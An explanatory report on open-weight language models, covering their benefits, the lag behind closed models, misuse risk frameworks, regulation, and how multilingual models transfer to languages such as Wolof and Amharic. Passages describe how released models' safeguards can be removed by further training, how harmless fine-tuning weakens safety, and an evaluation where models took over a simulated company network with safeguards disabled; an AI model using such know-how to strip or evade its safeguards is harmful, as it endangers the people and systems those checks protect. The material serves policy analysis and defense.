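Open release lets more people decide how models should behave. The developer of a closed model decides this alone, but anyone with the weights can change a model's behavior. A schoolbook publisher in Senegal, for example, may want a different approach to religious questions from the one a company in California chose. Changing a model takes expertise and computing power, however, and it does not remove the participatory ceiling that Suresh and colleagues described, because the original training data are already fixed.

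Open weights should also increase innovation, because developers can adapt a model using private data without sending that data to anyone. For example, Meta published W2v-BERT 2.0, a speech model pretrained on a large amount of multilingual audio. For DONDO, Azunre and colleagues fine-tuned it for 27 language varieties spoken in six African countries, then published the results for others to fine-tune again.

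One limit of open release is that the developer usually has no logs of what people ask or which answers they like, whereas closed developers have both and learn from them. Customization also splits users among many versions, which reduces economies of scale. This concern has become more pressing since 2024. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, predicts that closed labs may pull ahead in some areas by training directly on user feedback.

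Open models are nevertheless widely used. In a 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers using AI models used open ones, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The most common obstacles were the cost of infrastructure (27%), security, privacy or compliance concerns (26%), and maintenance (24%). Only 17% said the models did not perform well enough. Free weights remove one large cost, but users must still pay to run the model, which a small language organization may find harder than the average developer in this survey.

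Open weights let researchers examine a model's internal workings and repeat each other's experiments on exactly the same model. Companies regularly retire closed models, which makes earlier results impossible to reproduce. Safety filters can also interfere with research, such as simulations of how people really behave online, including when they are abusive. But researchers also need to compare a model with its training data to find out whether it amplified a bias or merely reproduced it, and they need information about that data to tell whether a high test score is genuine or the model had already seen the questions.

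Kapoor and colleagues make a similar argument about transparency. Outsiders can test an open model for problems that its developer overlooked, especially those affecting groups not represented on its staff. But they can learn little from the weights about where the data came from, how the developer treated the people who labeled it, or how much energy training used. A 2023 index found that major developers of open models tended to be more transparent than developers of closed models. Mozilla's more recent finding about the sixteen releases suggests that openness about data is still uncommon.

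The last benefit is more competition and less dependence on a few identical systems. Open weights let small companies build products without training a model, but training is still expensive. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of processor time, worth about $6 million at 2024 rental prices. Open weights also do little to reduce concentration in the market for AI chips.

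Usage figures from 2026 suggest real competition between open and closed models. On OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many models, eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 had open weights, according to Mozilla, and seven of those eight came from China. The figures leave out customers who go directly to companies such as OpenAI, so they probably overstate the open models' share.

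It is less clear that open release reduces homogenization. Interconnects describes the adoption of open models as "brutally concentrated" in a few of them. Customization could still make the results more varied, but a shared flaw is harder to fix than in a closed model, which the company hosting it can correct for everyone at once. A fix to an open model only works if each downstream developer adopts it, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

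### The gap to closed models

An open model is a less attractive starting point if it is much worse than the closed alternatives. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap as a length of time. He took an open model's score on a common index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached that score.

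On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A model's gap grows by a day every day, so it depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95.

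Most other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index, and it has another estimate of three months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. This may be because public test questions end up in training data, which would make the private tests more trustworthy. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

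These figures describe general ability, and the gap in Wolof or Fula could be much larger or smaller. For a team adapting a model to such a language, a delay of a few months probably matters less than how well the base model already handles the language.

### What four multilingual projects released

The open releases below differ in what they include and what uses they allow. BigScience published the most material but restricted its use. Meta described NLLB-200's training data in a paper and prohibited commercial use. The DONDO models have the fewest legal restrictions, but Azunre and colleagues trained them mainly on recordings of religious texts, so many users will need to adapt them to everyday speech. Prelude 9B was still in training in July 2026, and OpenEuroLLM offered its checkpoints for research, not for use in products. On its website, OpenEuroLLM promises to release data, documentation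 and code for its models.

| Model | Purpose | License | Weights | Other published material |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOM | Generating text in 46 languages | BigScience RAIL 1.0 (use-restricted) | Final model, and checkpoints from every 5,000 training steps | Training code, training logs, data cards, language shares |
| NLLB-200 | Translation between nearly 200 languages | CC BY-NC 4.0 (non-commercial) | Final models | Model card, and a paper describing the data and training method |
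| DONDO | Speech recognition in 27 African language varieties | Apache 2.0 (permissive) | 21 single-language and 5 multilingual models | Model cards, and a paper describing the data and training method |
| Prelude 9B | Base language model for 36 European languages | Apache 2.0 (permissive) | Intermediate checkpoints as of July 2026 | Training code, list of data sources, token counts by language, sample outputs |

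## Misuse, marginal risk and the arguments against open release

Developers can neither monitor nor recall open weights, so critics worry that people will use them to do harm. The 2021 Stanford survey considered whether this justified keeping models closed, using GPT-2 as its main example. In February 2019, OpenAI published only a small version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the training data because it wanted time to test for bias and prepare for misuse. It published the full version, with about 1.5 billion parameters, that November. Researchers call this approach staged release. By November, testing had revealed some of the model's abilities and weaknesses, but by no means all.

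The Stanford group weighed the public benefits of release against the risks. Few organizations can build such models, and their staff can't think of every use or test, so outside auditors will find things the developer missed. People can also adapt a published model to languages that companies ignore. Multilingual versions of BERT had shown that ability learned in one language carries over to others, and the group thought that adapting models to neglected languages could be a substantial benefit on its own.

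The group sorted possible attackers by their resources to judge the risks. A government that can run a large disinformation campaign or a cyberattack could probably build a similar model itself, so keeping one closed would not stop it. The group expected people who could use a published model but not build one to cause harm through spam, abuse, fake reviews and cheating on tests, and concluded that the benefits of release outweighed these harms. They still recommended releasing models in stages, with a neutral board deciding who gets early access. Otherwise a developer might pick friendly testers, and testers might fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

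This argument has weakened in two ways. Building a model as good as the best published ones now costs far more than it did in 2021, so fewer attackers could build their own. A large government still could, but a criminal gang could not. A person with few resources can also do more damage with a more capable model. GPT-2 could help them send more spam, but a model that can break into a company's network could let them do far worse without any more money or skill.

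### The case against publishing the most capable models

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made this objection in detail in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They agreed that open release had so far brought large net benefits for most software and AI, and they did not think the models of 2023 had reached the level where the most extreme risks begin. They were concerned with "highly capable" models, which perform well on a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a person or better. They feared that such models could help people make biological or chemical weapons, or attack power grids and other critical infrastructure. The best open-weight models of 2026 probably fit their definition of "highly capable".

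Supporters of open release often point to open-source software, where publishing the code has helped defenders more than attackers. Volunteers find a bug, someone writes a fix, and users install it. Seger and colleagues expected open release of highly capable models to help attackers more. Attackers can remove a published model's safeguards and may be able to train new dangerous abilities into it. They can also study the weights to discover exploits that would otherwise be hard to find. Flaws are harder to fix in models than in software, because finding the cause takes a lot of time and money and there may be no simple fix. Even when there is one, malicious users have every reason not to install it.

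A developer can't establish before release that an open model is safe, because the tests don't cover the changes other people will make to it. Seger and colleagues therefore recommended that developers assess how someone might modify a model, and that they withhold some highly capable models, at least at first. They also wanted governments to enforce safety rules where the stakes are high enough, for example through liability law, licensing or fines.

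They proposed staged release and structured access as other ways to get some of the benefits of openness. Under structured access, the developer keeps the weights and offers the model through an online service, with permissions that vary by user. Auditors and safety researchers might get deeper access than ordinary customers. They also suggested involving the public in decisions about how to develop and govern models, to spread control over AI more widely.

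These alternatives would affect language projects differently. Staged release would delay a team working on Wolof by some months, but the team would eventually get the weights. Structured access would be a bigger obstacle, because a company's fine-tuning service doesn't usually let customers change the tokenizer or resume pretraining on a large body of new text. Audits help Wolof speakers only if some of the auditors know Wolof. Seger and colleagues acknowledged that their alternatives had shortcomings, and these ones matter a lot to anyone whose language the developer does not support.

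### Marginal risk in six steps

Much of the disagreement over open release is about marginal risk, which Kapoor and colleagues define as the risk of misuse that an open model adds beyond closed models and existing technology such as web search. For example, open language models can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can the internet. Two studies from early 2024 found that access to a language model did not significantly increase people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with internet access. Researchers testing the same model could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they take the internet into account.

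Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of a given kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat: what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, and who that would be. A lone hacker and a government have very different means.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models. Scammers were sending targeted fraudulent emails long before language models could write them.
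3. Describe the defenses that exist without open models, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defenses. The comparison can also be with a closed release, whose safeguards sometimes fail too.
5. Judge how easily people can defend against the added risk, including with new tools that use open models themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve or get cheaper.

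They then checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks. They added that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily flawed, but can't by itself show that open models make society less safe.

A lack of evidence for added risk does not show that the risk is low, so it matters who has to provide the evidence. If critics must prove harm before a developer withholds a model, the proof may come after the weights are already public. Requiring developers to prove safety first would mean that some harmless models are never released.

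Kapoor and colleagues also noted that the framework gives no way to weigh risks against benefits, leaves out what society loses when a developer withholds a model, and covers only risks that people have already identified.

The baseline also moves, because each published model becomes part of the existing technology against which people judge the next one. Suppose that each release makes some kind of attack 5% more common than before. Nobody would object much to any single release, but fourteen in a row would nearly double the number of attacks. Tse and colleagues, who drew up the risk framework for open-weight models at Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI, raise the same concern. They cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.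 They recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend as well as each release.

### Sexual images made without consent

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases. One was the use of image software to make sexual pictures of people without their consent, where the marginal risk was considerable even in 2024. The victims are often public figures or people the user knows.

People committed this abuse before foundation models existed, using Photoshop and later face-swapping programs, and one automated Telegram account had already produced more than 100,000 sexualized images of women. Open image models made the abuse worse because people could fine-tune them to depict a particular person and share the fine-tuned models, which others could then use without any skill. A company that runs a closed image generator can block such requests, but users of an open one can get around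 the restrictions. By 2024 there had been several incidents with clear victims.

Defending against non-consensual intimate images is also difficult. Many of the models that can produce them are already widely available and run on a phone or laptop, so restricting future releases would not help much. Kapoor and colleagues thought it more practical to target models tailored for this abuse and to limit the spread of the images. The nonprofit StopNCII, for example, coordinates their removal across platforms. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish such images, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Enforcement will remain difficult on anonymous and encrypted services.

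The clearest known harm of open release is the production of synthetic child sexual abuse material. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making it.

### Finding software flaws, in 2024 and in 2026

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low in the other case, automated vulnerability detection, which uses software to find security flaws in other software. Attackers had long had free tools for this, including fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what makes it crash. Defenders had the same tools, along with layered security and rewards for people who report bugs. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated vulnerability detection with open models. Keeping a model closed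 would not have helped much either, because a request to find flaws in a piece of code looks the same whether it comes from an attacker or the code's owner.

They stated their assumptions, so the judgment can now be checked. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defense would not change dramatically as models improved.

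Models have become much better at finding software flaws. In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the fixes, SC Media UK reported in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) that attackers had successfully attacked a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but it knew of no mass exploitation.

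Models can also carry out a whole break-in. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that these two OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and the institute had switched off their safeguards. Attackers using a closed model would normally face its safeguards, but they can remove those of an open model.

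Both of these models are closed, so the question is how soon open ones will catch up. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites the institute's July estimate that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind in cyber abilities. Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). A closed model first beat the institute's smaller, weakly defended test network in April 2026. With a lag of six or seven months, an open model would have matched that in October or November, and one would match the institute's December result around the middle of 2027.

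| Step | Judgment in 2024 | Situation in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat | Hackers, small groups and states search for flaws with software tools | Models can also exploit the flaws, so people with little skill become a more serious threat |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have fuzzers and similar tools | Higher, since closed models can help attackers who get past the safeguards |
| Existing defenses | Layered security, rewards for reporting bugs | The same, plus audits with the best closed models |
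| Evidence of marginal risk | No known successful use of open models by attackers | Open models follow closed ones within months, and researchers have found versions that people tuned for malicious tasks |
| Ease of defense | AI helps defenders more, because they have better access to their own systems | Depends on whether owners install fixes before attackers find the flaws |
| Assumptions | Defenders have better tools, and the balance with attackers stays about the same | Defenders have better tools for a few months at a time, and the balance may be changing |

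The gap of several months partly supports the 2024 analysis, because defenders can use the stronger closed models to find flaws before open models can. But a fix protects only those who install it, and small organizations with nobody in charge of security are often slow to install fixes. The evidence is also mostly about what models can do in tests. Records of attacks that would have failed without open models would be more convincing.

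Developers can no longer assume by default that a model near the frontier poses low marginal risk, and they should redo all six steps before publishing one. The original reasoning still holds for a model well below the best open ones, because attackers can already download something better.

### Lower thresholds for open models

Tse and colleagues adapted a framework that an earlier team had written mainly for closed models. Under that framework, a developer compares a model's dangerous abilities with "yellow lines", which are early warnings, and "red lines", which mark unacceptable outcomes. Many of the responses it recommends at a yellow line, such as checking customers' identities and filtering what they type, require the developer to keep control of the model. Tse and colleagues concluded that an open-weight model should therefore count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of ability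 than a closed one. Z.AI's endorsement is notable because it publishes open-weight models and would have to meet the stricter standard.

Tse and colleagues base the judgment of whether a model is acceptable to publish on four factors. Three raise the risk: where people deploy the model, who might misuse it, and what it can do. The fourth, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, determines how much risk is tolerable. The answer for the same model could therefore change from year to year, for example from no to yes if defenses improve. They give no formula and recommend a "holistic judgment", so two developers could honestly disagree about the same model.

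They correct the 2021 division of attackers into those with and without resources by distinguishing ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and organizations with resources similar to the model developer's. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A developer should therefore test the most dangerous version that a well-resourced team could produce, even if the original model refuses dangerous requests.

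The result of the assessment places a model in one of three zones:

| Zone | What the developer does |
| --- | --- |
| Green (broadly acceptable, including likely modified versions) | Publish the weights, with documentation and basic safety practices |
| Yellow (tolerable with safeguards) | Release in stages, or give access only to vetted users or through an online service |
| Red (unacceptable) | Suspend the release and evaluate the model again |

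Z.AI presents its own GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Citing the risk of misuse, the company first had vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights after finishing its safety evaluations. OpenAI released GPT-2 in a similar way, but Z.AI chose its outside testers for their security expertise. The example would be more persuasive if someone other than Z.AI had described it.

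Tse and colleagues would match safety measures to how a model compares with closed ones. Open models that surpass the best closed models need the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring. Those that match the closed frontier need standardized evaluations. Models well below it need only simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community. This last group would include most models built for a single language. Tse and colleagues left out the risk of humans losing control of AI because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

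The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has been cited for the view that the benefits of openness may outweigh the additional risk. The report does not settle who is responsible when someone modifies an open model and causes harm with it. The original developer did not do it, and the person who did may be impossible to find.

### Safeguards that survive release

Seger and Bommasani had worked on papers that reached quite different conclusions about open release, but both contributed to the study by Casper and colleagues. It lists sixteen unsolved technical problems, most of which arise because people can remove a model's safeguards after release. A filter that runs alongside the model is trivial to switch off. Safeguards trained into the model are harder to remove, but Casper and colleagues write that enough further training can undo them in any model. Developers can only hope to make this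 difficult enough that few people do it.

Omitting dangerous material from the pretraining data looks more promising, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired. Recent experiments have greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological weapons this way, and the effect held up well when researchers tried to reverse it. One team's filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work better for whole technical fields than for general tendencies such as toxicity, and it didn't work in one test with gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can also still use it if someone supplies it in a document.

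Casper and colleagues mention the many languages of the web as one reason why filtering at this scale is difficult. A filter that works well in English may miss dangerous text in other languages or remove harmless text. Removing harmless text would do the most damage in languages that have little text. Losing a tenth of the data would make little difference in English but could matter in Wolof.

Teams that adapt models to new languages can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe. A chat model trained further on Wolof folk tales and news could therefore answer requests the original refused. The group adapting it should repeat the safety tests afterward, ideally in Wolof as well as in the original model's main languages.

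Developers themselves did little testing of how their open-weight models could be misused. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported, before release, the results of deliberately trying to turn the model to harmful uses. Researchers also have no standard way to run such tests, and safeguards that withstand one kind of modification may fail against another.

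Casper and colleagues discuss split deployment, a technique for staged release in which users run part of the model on their own machines and the developer keeps the rest on its server. This lets the developer observe unexpected uses before it publishes everything. However, constant communication between the two parts slows the model down, and researchers don't know how easily users could reconstruct the missing part. After release, developers can try to trace copies by using watermarks, which are hidden signatures in the weights, or by inferring which model a variant comes from. These methods help people find out how far a model has spread, but they don't prevent misuse.

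### Laws and bills

The European Union's AI Act gives open models a partial exemption. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to have a policy for respecting copyright, publish a summary of the training data, keep technical documentation for regulators, and give information to companies that build on the model. A provider is exempt from the last two requirements if its license lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and if it publishes the weights and information about the model's design and use. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a license that permits only non-commercial use does not qualify.

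The exemption does not apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Their providers must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb puts the operations at six per parameter per token. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time, so if Moonshot AI trained it on 20 trillion tokens, the total would be:

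6 × 104 billion × 20 trillion ≈ 1.2 × 10^25

That is just over the threshold. A team that resumed pretraining of a 9-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of a new language would need about 5 × 10^20 operations, nearly 20,000 times less than the threshold. Someone who modifies another company's model becomes its provider under the Act only if the change is significant. The Commission's guidelines suggest setting that limit at a third of the computation used to train the original model, which few language projects will come near.

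In October 2026, the Chinese government proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Existing Chinese models would therefore stay available, but future releases could face an extra licensing step. Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models, so language projects in other countries that depend on them could get the next version late or not at all.

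The US Congress is considering bills with conflicting aims. Biometric Update reported in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* that one bill, from 2025, would ban the deployment of any covered model, explicitly including open-source release, unless the developer takes part in a Department of Energy testing program. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day.

Three newer bills, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with the power to block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Critics say the SAFE AI Act would force developers to get permission to publish. Hashim and colleagues instead apply the term "licensing regime" to the MONITOR Act, because it would require approval before each advanced model is released.

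The SAFE AI Act's sponsors describe something milder than its critics do. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and does not mention open weights. The emergency power works well against a model on a company's servers, because the company can switch it off, but it does little once thousands of people have downloaded the weights. To use it effectively on an open model, the regulator would have to act before publication, so the critics' description could be accurate for open developers even if it is wrong for closed ones.

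Other proposals would encourage open release. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) covers legislation to promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of using Chinese ones. Hedlin wants the government to make safer American open-weight models a national priority, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes legal protection, or a "safe harbor", for open weights.

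Most of the industry has taken the same side. In July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering limits on open-weight models, Nvidia organized an open letter opposing the limits. Masnick noted on the technology site Techdirt that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the original signatories. Google and OpenAI signed within days, but Anthropic, which has published no open-weight models, did not. Anthropic said it opposed a ban, though Masnick argued that the restrictions it did support would remove most of what makes open models useful. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in open models, since people who run them need chips.

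## How a shared base model carries over to languages with little data

Publishing a model helps speakers of Wolof or Fula only if some of what it learned from other languages carries over to theirs. The Stanford group expected such carryover when they argued for open release in 2021.

They were less confident in another chapter of the same survey. The multilingual models of the time each covered around 100 languages, and training on all of them together helps those with little data only if languages share structures and patterns. The group thought this a reasonable assumption, and experiments had found a surprising amount of transfer. But the models worked best in languages similar to those with the most training text, and nobody knew how well they could represent a language very different from English. Languages also competed for a model's parameters, and English text was far more plentiful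 than other text and often cleaner and more varied. Researchers have since measured most of these effects.

### One set of weights for every language

Cross-lingual transfer is the ability a model gains in one language from training on others. A typical multilingual model has one tokenizer and one set of weights for all its languages, and its developers mix the languages' text together in pretraining. Training that adjusts the weights to predict French better therefore also changes how the model processes Spanish. Languages with the same script also share tokens. For example, a model can use the same token for "information" in French and English.

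Researchers usually test transfer by fine-tuning a model on labeled examples in one language and scoring it in another, without any labeled examples in the second. For example, they might fine-tune on English film reviews marked positive or negative, then test on Swahili reviews. They call this zero-shot transfer, although the model has often been pretrained on plenty of Swahili text without the labels. The test became common after the release of multilingual BERT, which Google pretrained on 104 languages, according to *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* (2026).

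Harder tasks transfer less well. *Analyzing Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer in Supervised NLP Tasks* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) tested XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT. Transfer was strongest for rating how similar two sentences were in meaning, weaker for classifying opinions, and weakest for answering questions about a passage.

### What predicts transfer

Evidence is mixed on whether a base model carries over best to languages related to those it was pretrained on. In the experiments of *Match the Script, Adapt if Multilingual* (2022), the most important factor was whether the new language shared a script with one of the pretraining languages, though belonging to the same family also helped.

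In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in a much larger study of 774 training runs. To score how much a second language helps, they trained one model on 42 billion tokens of the target language and recorded its loss. They then trained another on an even mixture of the two languages and counted the tokens it needed to reach the same loss. If the second language has no effect, the mixed model needs 84 billion tokens, because only half of them are in the target language, and the score is 0. If it needs only 63 billion, the score is (84 − 63) / 42 = 0.5. If it needs 105 billion, the score is −0.5, which means the second language hindered learning of the target language.

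They measured 80 language pairs this way and estimated the rest of a 38-by-38 table from other training data. The mean score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. The published table uses normalized scores, so the difference between the groups is probably more informative than the minus signs. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 target languages. Urdu and Pashto had negative scores with every other language. Transfer was often one-sided. Except in closely related pairs such as French and Spanish, knowing that one language helped another was a poor guide to whether the second helped the first.

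Other studies put more weight on how much text in the target language the model was trained on. Some models trained on nominally English text also work in other languages, and *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (2022) traces much of this to stray foreign text in the training data. The amount of such text generally predicted performance better than a language's similarity to English did. *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* (2025) reports the same for tests of word meaning, and adds that the languages with the most text also tend to be the most similar in syntax, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) concludes that the best measure of similarity depends on the task.

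A team can't predict transfer precisely from any of this. A base model whose training data included the script and at least some of the language is the safer choice, but a quick trial would be more reliable than a table of language families.

### How languages compete

Adding languages to a model of fixed size tends to make it worse at each of them. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. Longpre and colleagues fitted a formula to it, in which K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens per language:

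loss = L∞ + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^(−0.04) / D^β

L∞ is the loss that no amount of training would remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size. It grows as K grows, so languages compete for parameters. The third term is the loss due to limited data. It shrinks slightly as K grows, because training on one language helps a little with the others. Both exponents are small.

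To serve four times as many languages without performing worse in any of them, a developer would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much training text, which together require about 3.8 times the computation. Each language would then need about 32% less text than before. However, the calculation assumes equal amounts of training text in every language, whereas BLOOM was trained on about 1,750 times as much Hindi as Wolof.

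The benefit of each extra language may also shrink quickly. In *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025), the largest gain came from adding a second language to English-only training. The curve fitted to the later results implies that going from two languages to ten would raise accuracy by less than two percentage points.

### The tokenization penalty

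Besides having to compete for parameters, a language can be at a disadvantage because of how the tokenizer splits its text. Developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary from the sequences that occur most often in their text, which is usually mostly English. The tokenizer therefore splits words in other languages into more tokens, and in a script the vocabulary barely covers, a single character can take several. Companies charge by the token, so the same message costs more in those languages.

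In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) measured tokens per word in 19 African languages using professionally translated sentences. With OpenAI's GPT-5 tokenizer, English averaged 1.22 tokens per word and Amharic, the language Ethiopia's government uses most, 8.97.

At the average rate, the ten-word sentence "The clinic opens at eight and closes at five today" comes to about 12 tokens. The table estimates the number of tokens for ten words in three African languages in the same way. The costs shown are for a million such messages with replies of the same length, at the prices in Somide's study, which are $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written.

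| Language | Tokens for ten words | Cost of a million messages and replies | Words that fit in 128,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 12.2 | $153 | 105,000 |
| Hausa | 16.4 | $205 | 78,000 |
| Yoruba | 22.6 | $283 | 57,000 |
| Amharic | 89.7 | $1,121 | 14,000 |

The last column concerns the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take into account at once. An Amharic chatbot has to drop earlier parts of a conversation, or documents it could have consulted, much sooner than an English one. The Amharic chatbot also takes about seven times as long to write a reply with the same number of words.

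These ratios compare tokens per word, so they don't quite measure how many more tokens a language needs to express the same meaning, which is how Somide uses them. A translation may have more or fewer words than the original. Amharic often puts into one word what English spreads over several. If the Amharic version of the clinic sentence had seven words, it would need about 63 tokens, which is five times as many as the English version, not seven times. For Yoruba, the ratio may be too low. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) estimates how much equivalent content fits in the context window. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, its estimate for Yoruba is less than half of English, while Somide's figures give 54%. It also estimates that Bengali needs 1.56 times as many tokens as English, so a window of 128,000 tokens holds Bengali text that would take about 82,000 tokens in English.

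A developer can reduce the penalty by choosing a different vocabulary. With Google's Gemma 4, Amharic needs about 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English, compared with 7.4 times for GPT-5. But a good tokenizer doesn't make a model good at a language. Wolof and Swahili both need about 1.5 times as many tokens per word as English, yet GPT-4o averaged 37% on three tests in Wolof and 74% in Swahili, probably because it was trained on far more Swahili. Somide found practically no correlation between the penalty and accuracy across 15 languages.

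### Adapting a released model

A team that has a model's weights can change its vocabulary and teach it a new language. Joshi, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) did this for Hindi in *Beyond Initialization Loss*, using one of Nvidia's Nemotron models. Only 1,569 of the model's 131,072 tokens contained any Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. They added 25,600 Hindi tokens from another model's tokenizer, which cut the average from 1.95 to 1.25 tokens per Hindi word. A context window of 128,000 tokens would then hold about 102,000 Hindi words, up from 66,000.

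The model can't yet use these tokens because it has no vectors for them. A vector is a long list of numbers, and the model uses one to read each token and usually another to calculate the token's probability when writing. The team has to choose starting values for the new vectors. A standard software library sets each one close to the average of all the old ones. *Expanding the Lexicon of Ge'ez Based African Languages* (2026) describes a similar method for Amharic and Tigrinya, in which all new tokens start with identical vectors and become distinct only through further training.

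New vectors work better when each is built from the pieces into which the old tokenizer split the word. Singh, Yadavalli and colleagues (2026) give the example of the German word *Geschwindigkeit* ("speed") in *BuzzASR*, a speech recognition project. The old tokenizer cut it into G, esch, wind and igkeit, so they averaged those four vectors, each weighted at 25%. Joshi and colleagues tested alternatives, including weighting the pieces by length, which would give G 7%, esch and wind 27% each, and igkeit 40%.

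Joshi and colleagues compared more than 20 methods. The best one used equal weights for the reading vectors, rescaled them to match existing Hindi vectors, and used length weights for the writing vectors. It reached about the same loss as the default method in less than a sixth of the training steps. A method's loss before training was a poor predictor of how well it would do, but a 50-step trial was a reliable one. That trial used about 420 million tokens, which is a small amount for Hindi but more than twice the Zulu text in FineWeb-2, a large public web collection.

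### Continued pretraining and forgetting

Next, the team resumes pretraining on text in the new language, though the model can lose older abilities as its weights change. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) trained Llama 2 further on about 4.7 billion tokens of Basque, either alone or with English making up 20% of the mixture. They tested it on Basque multiple-choice questions and on simple patterns. In one pattern, the prompt gives lists of three numbers, each followed by its largest number, and the model has to do the same for a new list without being told the rule.

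| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Perplexity in Basque | Basque questions | Patterns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before adaptation | 23.6 | 27.4% | 44.7% |
| Trained on Basque alone | 3.6 | 28.9% | 20.1% |
| Trained on Basque and English | 3.4 | 34.1% | 43.4% |

The model trained on Basque alone lost much of its in-context learning, an ability that has little to do with any particular language. Its score on the pattern tests fell almost to zero in the first few training steps and recovered only partly. Perplexity barely differed between the two adapted models, so a team tracking only perplexity would have missed this loss. Including English in the first 10% of training worked about as well as including it throughout. Newer models may be less affected, since leaving out English lowered Llama 3.1's score on the Basque questions by less than one point.

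### Starting from a base model or a chat model

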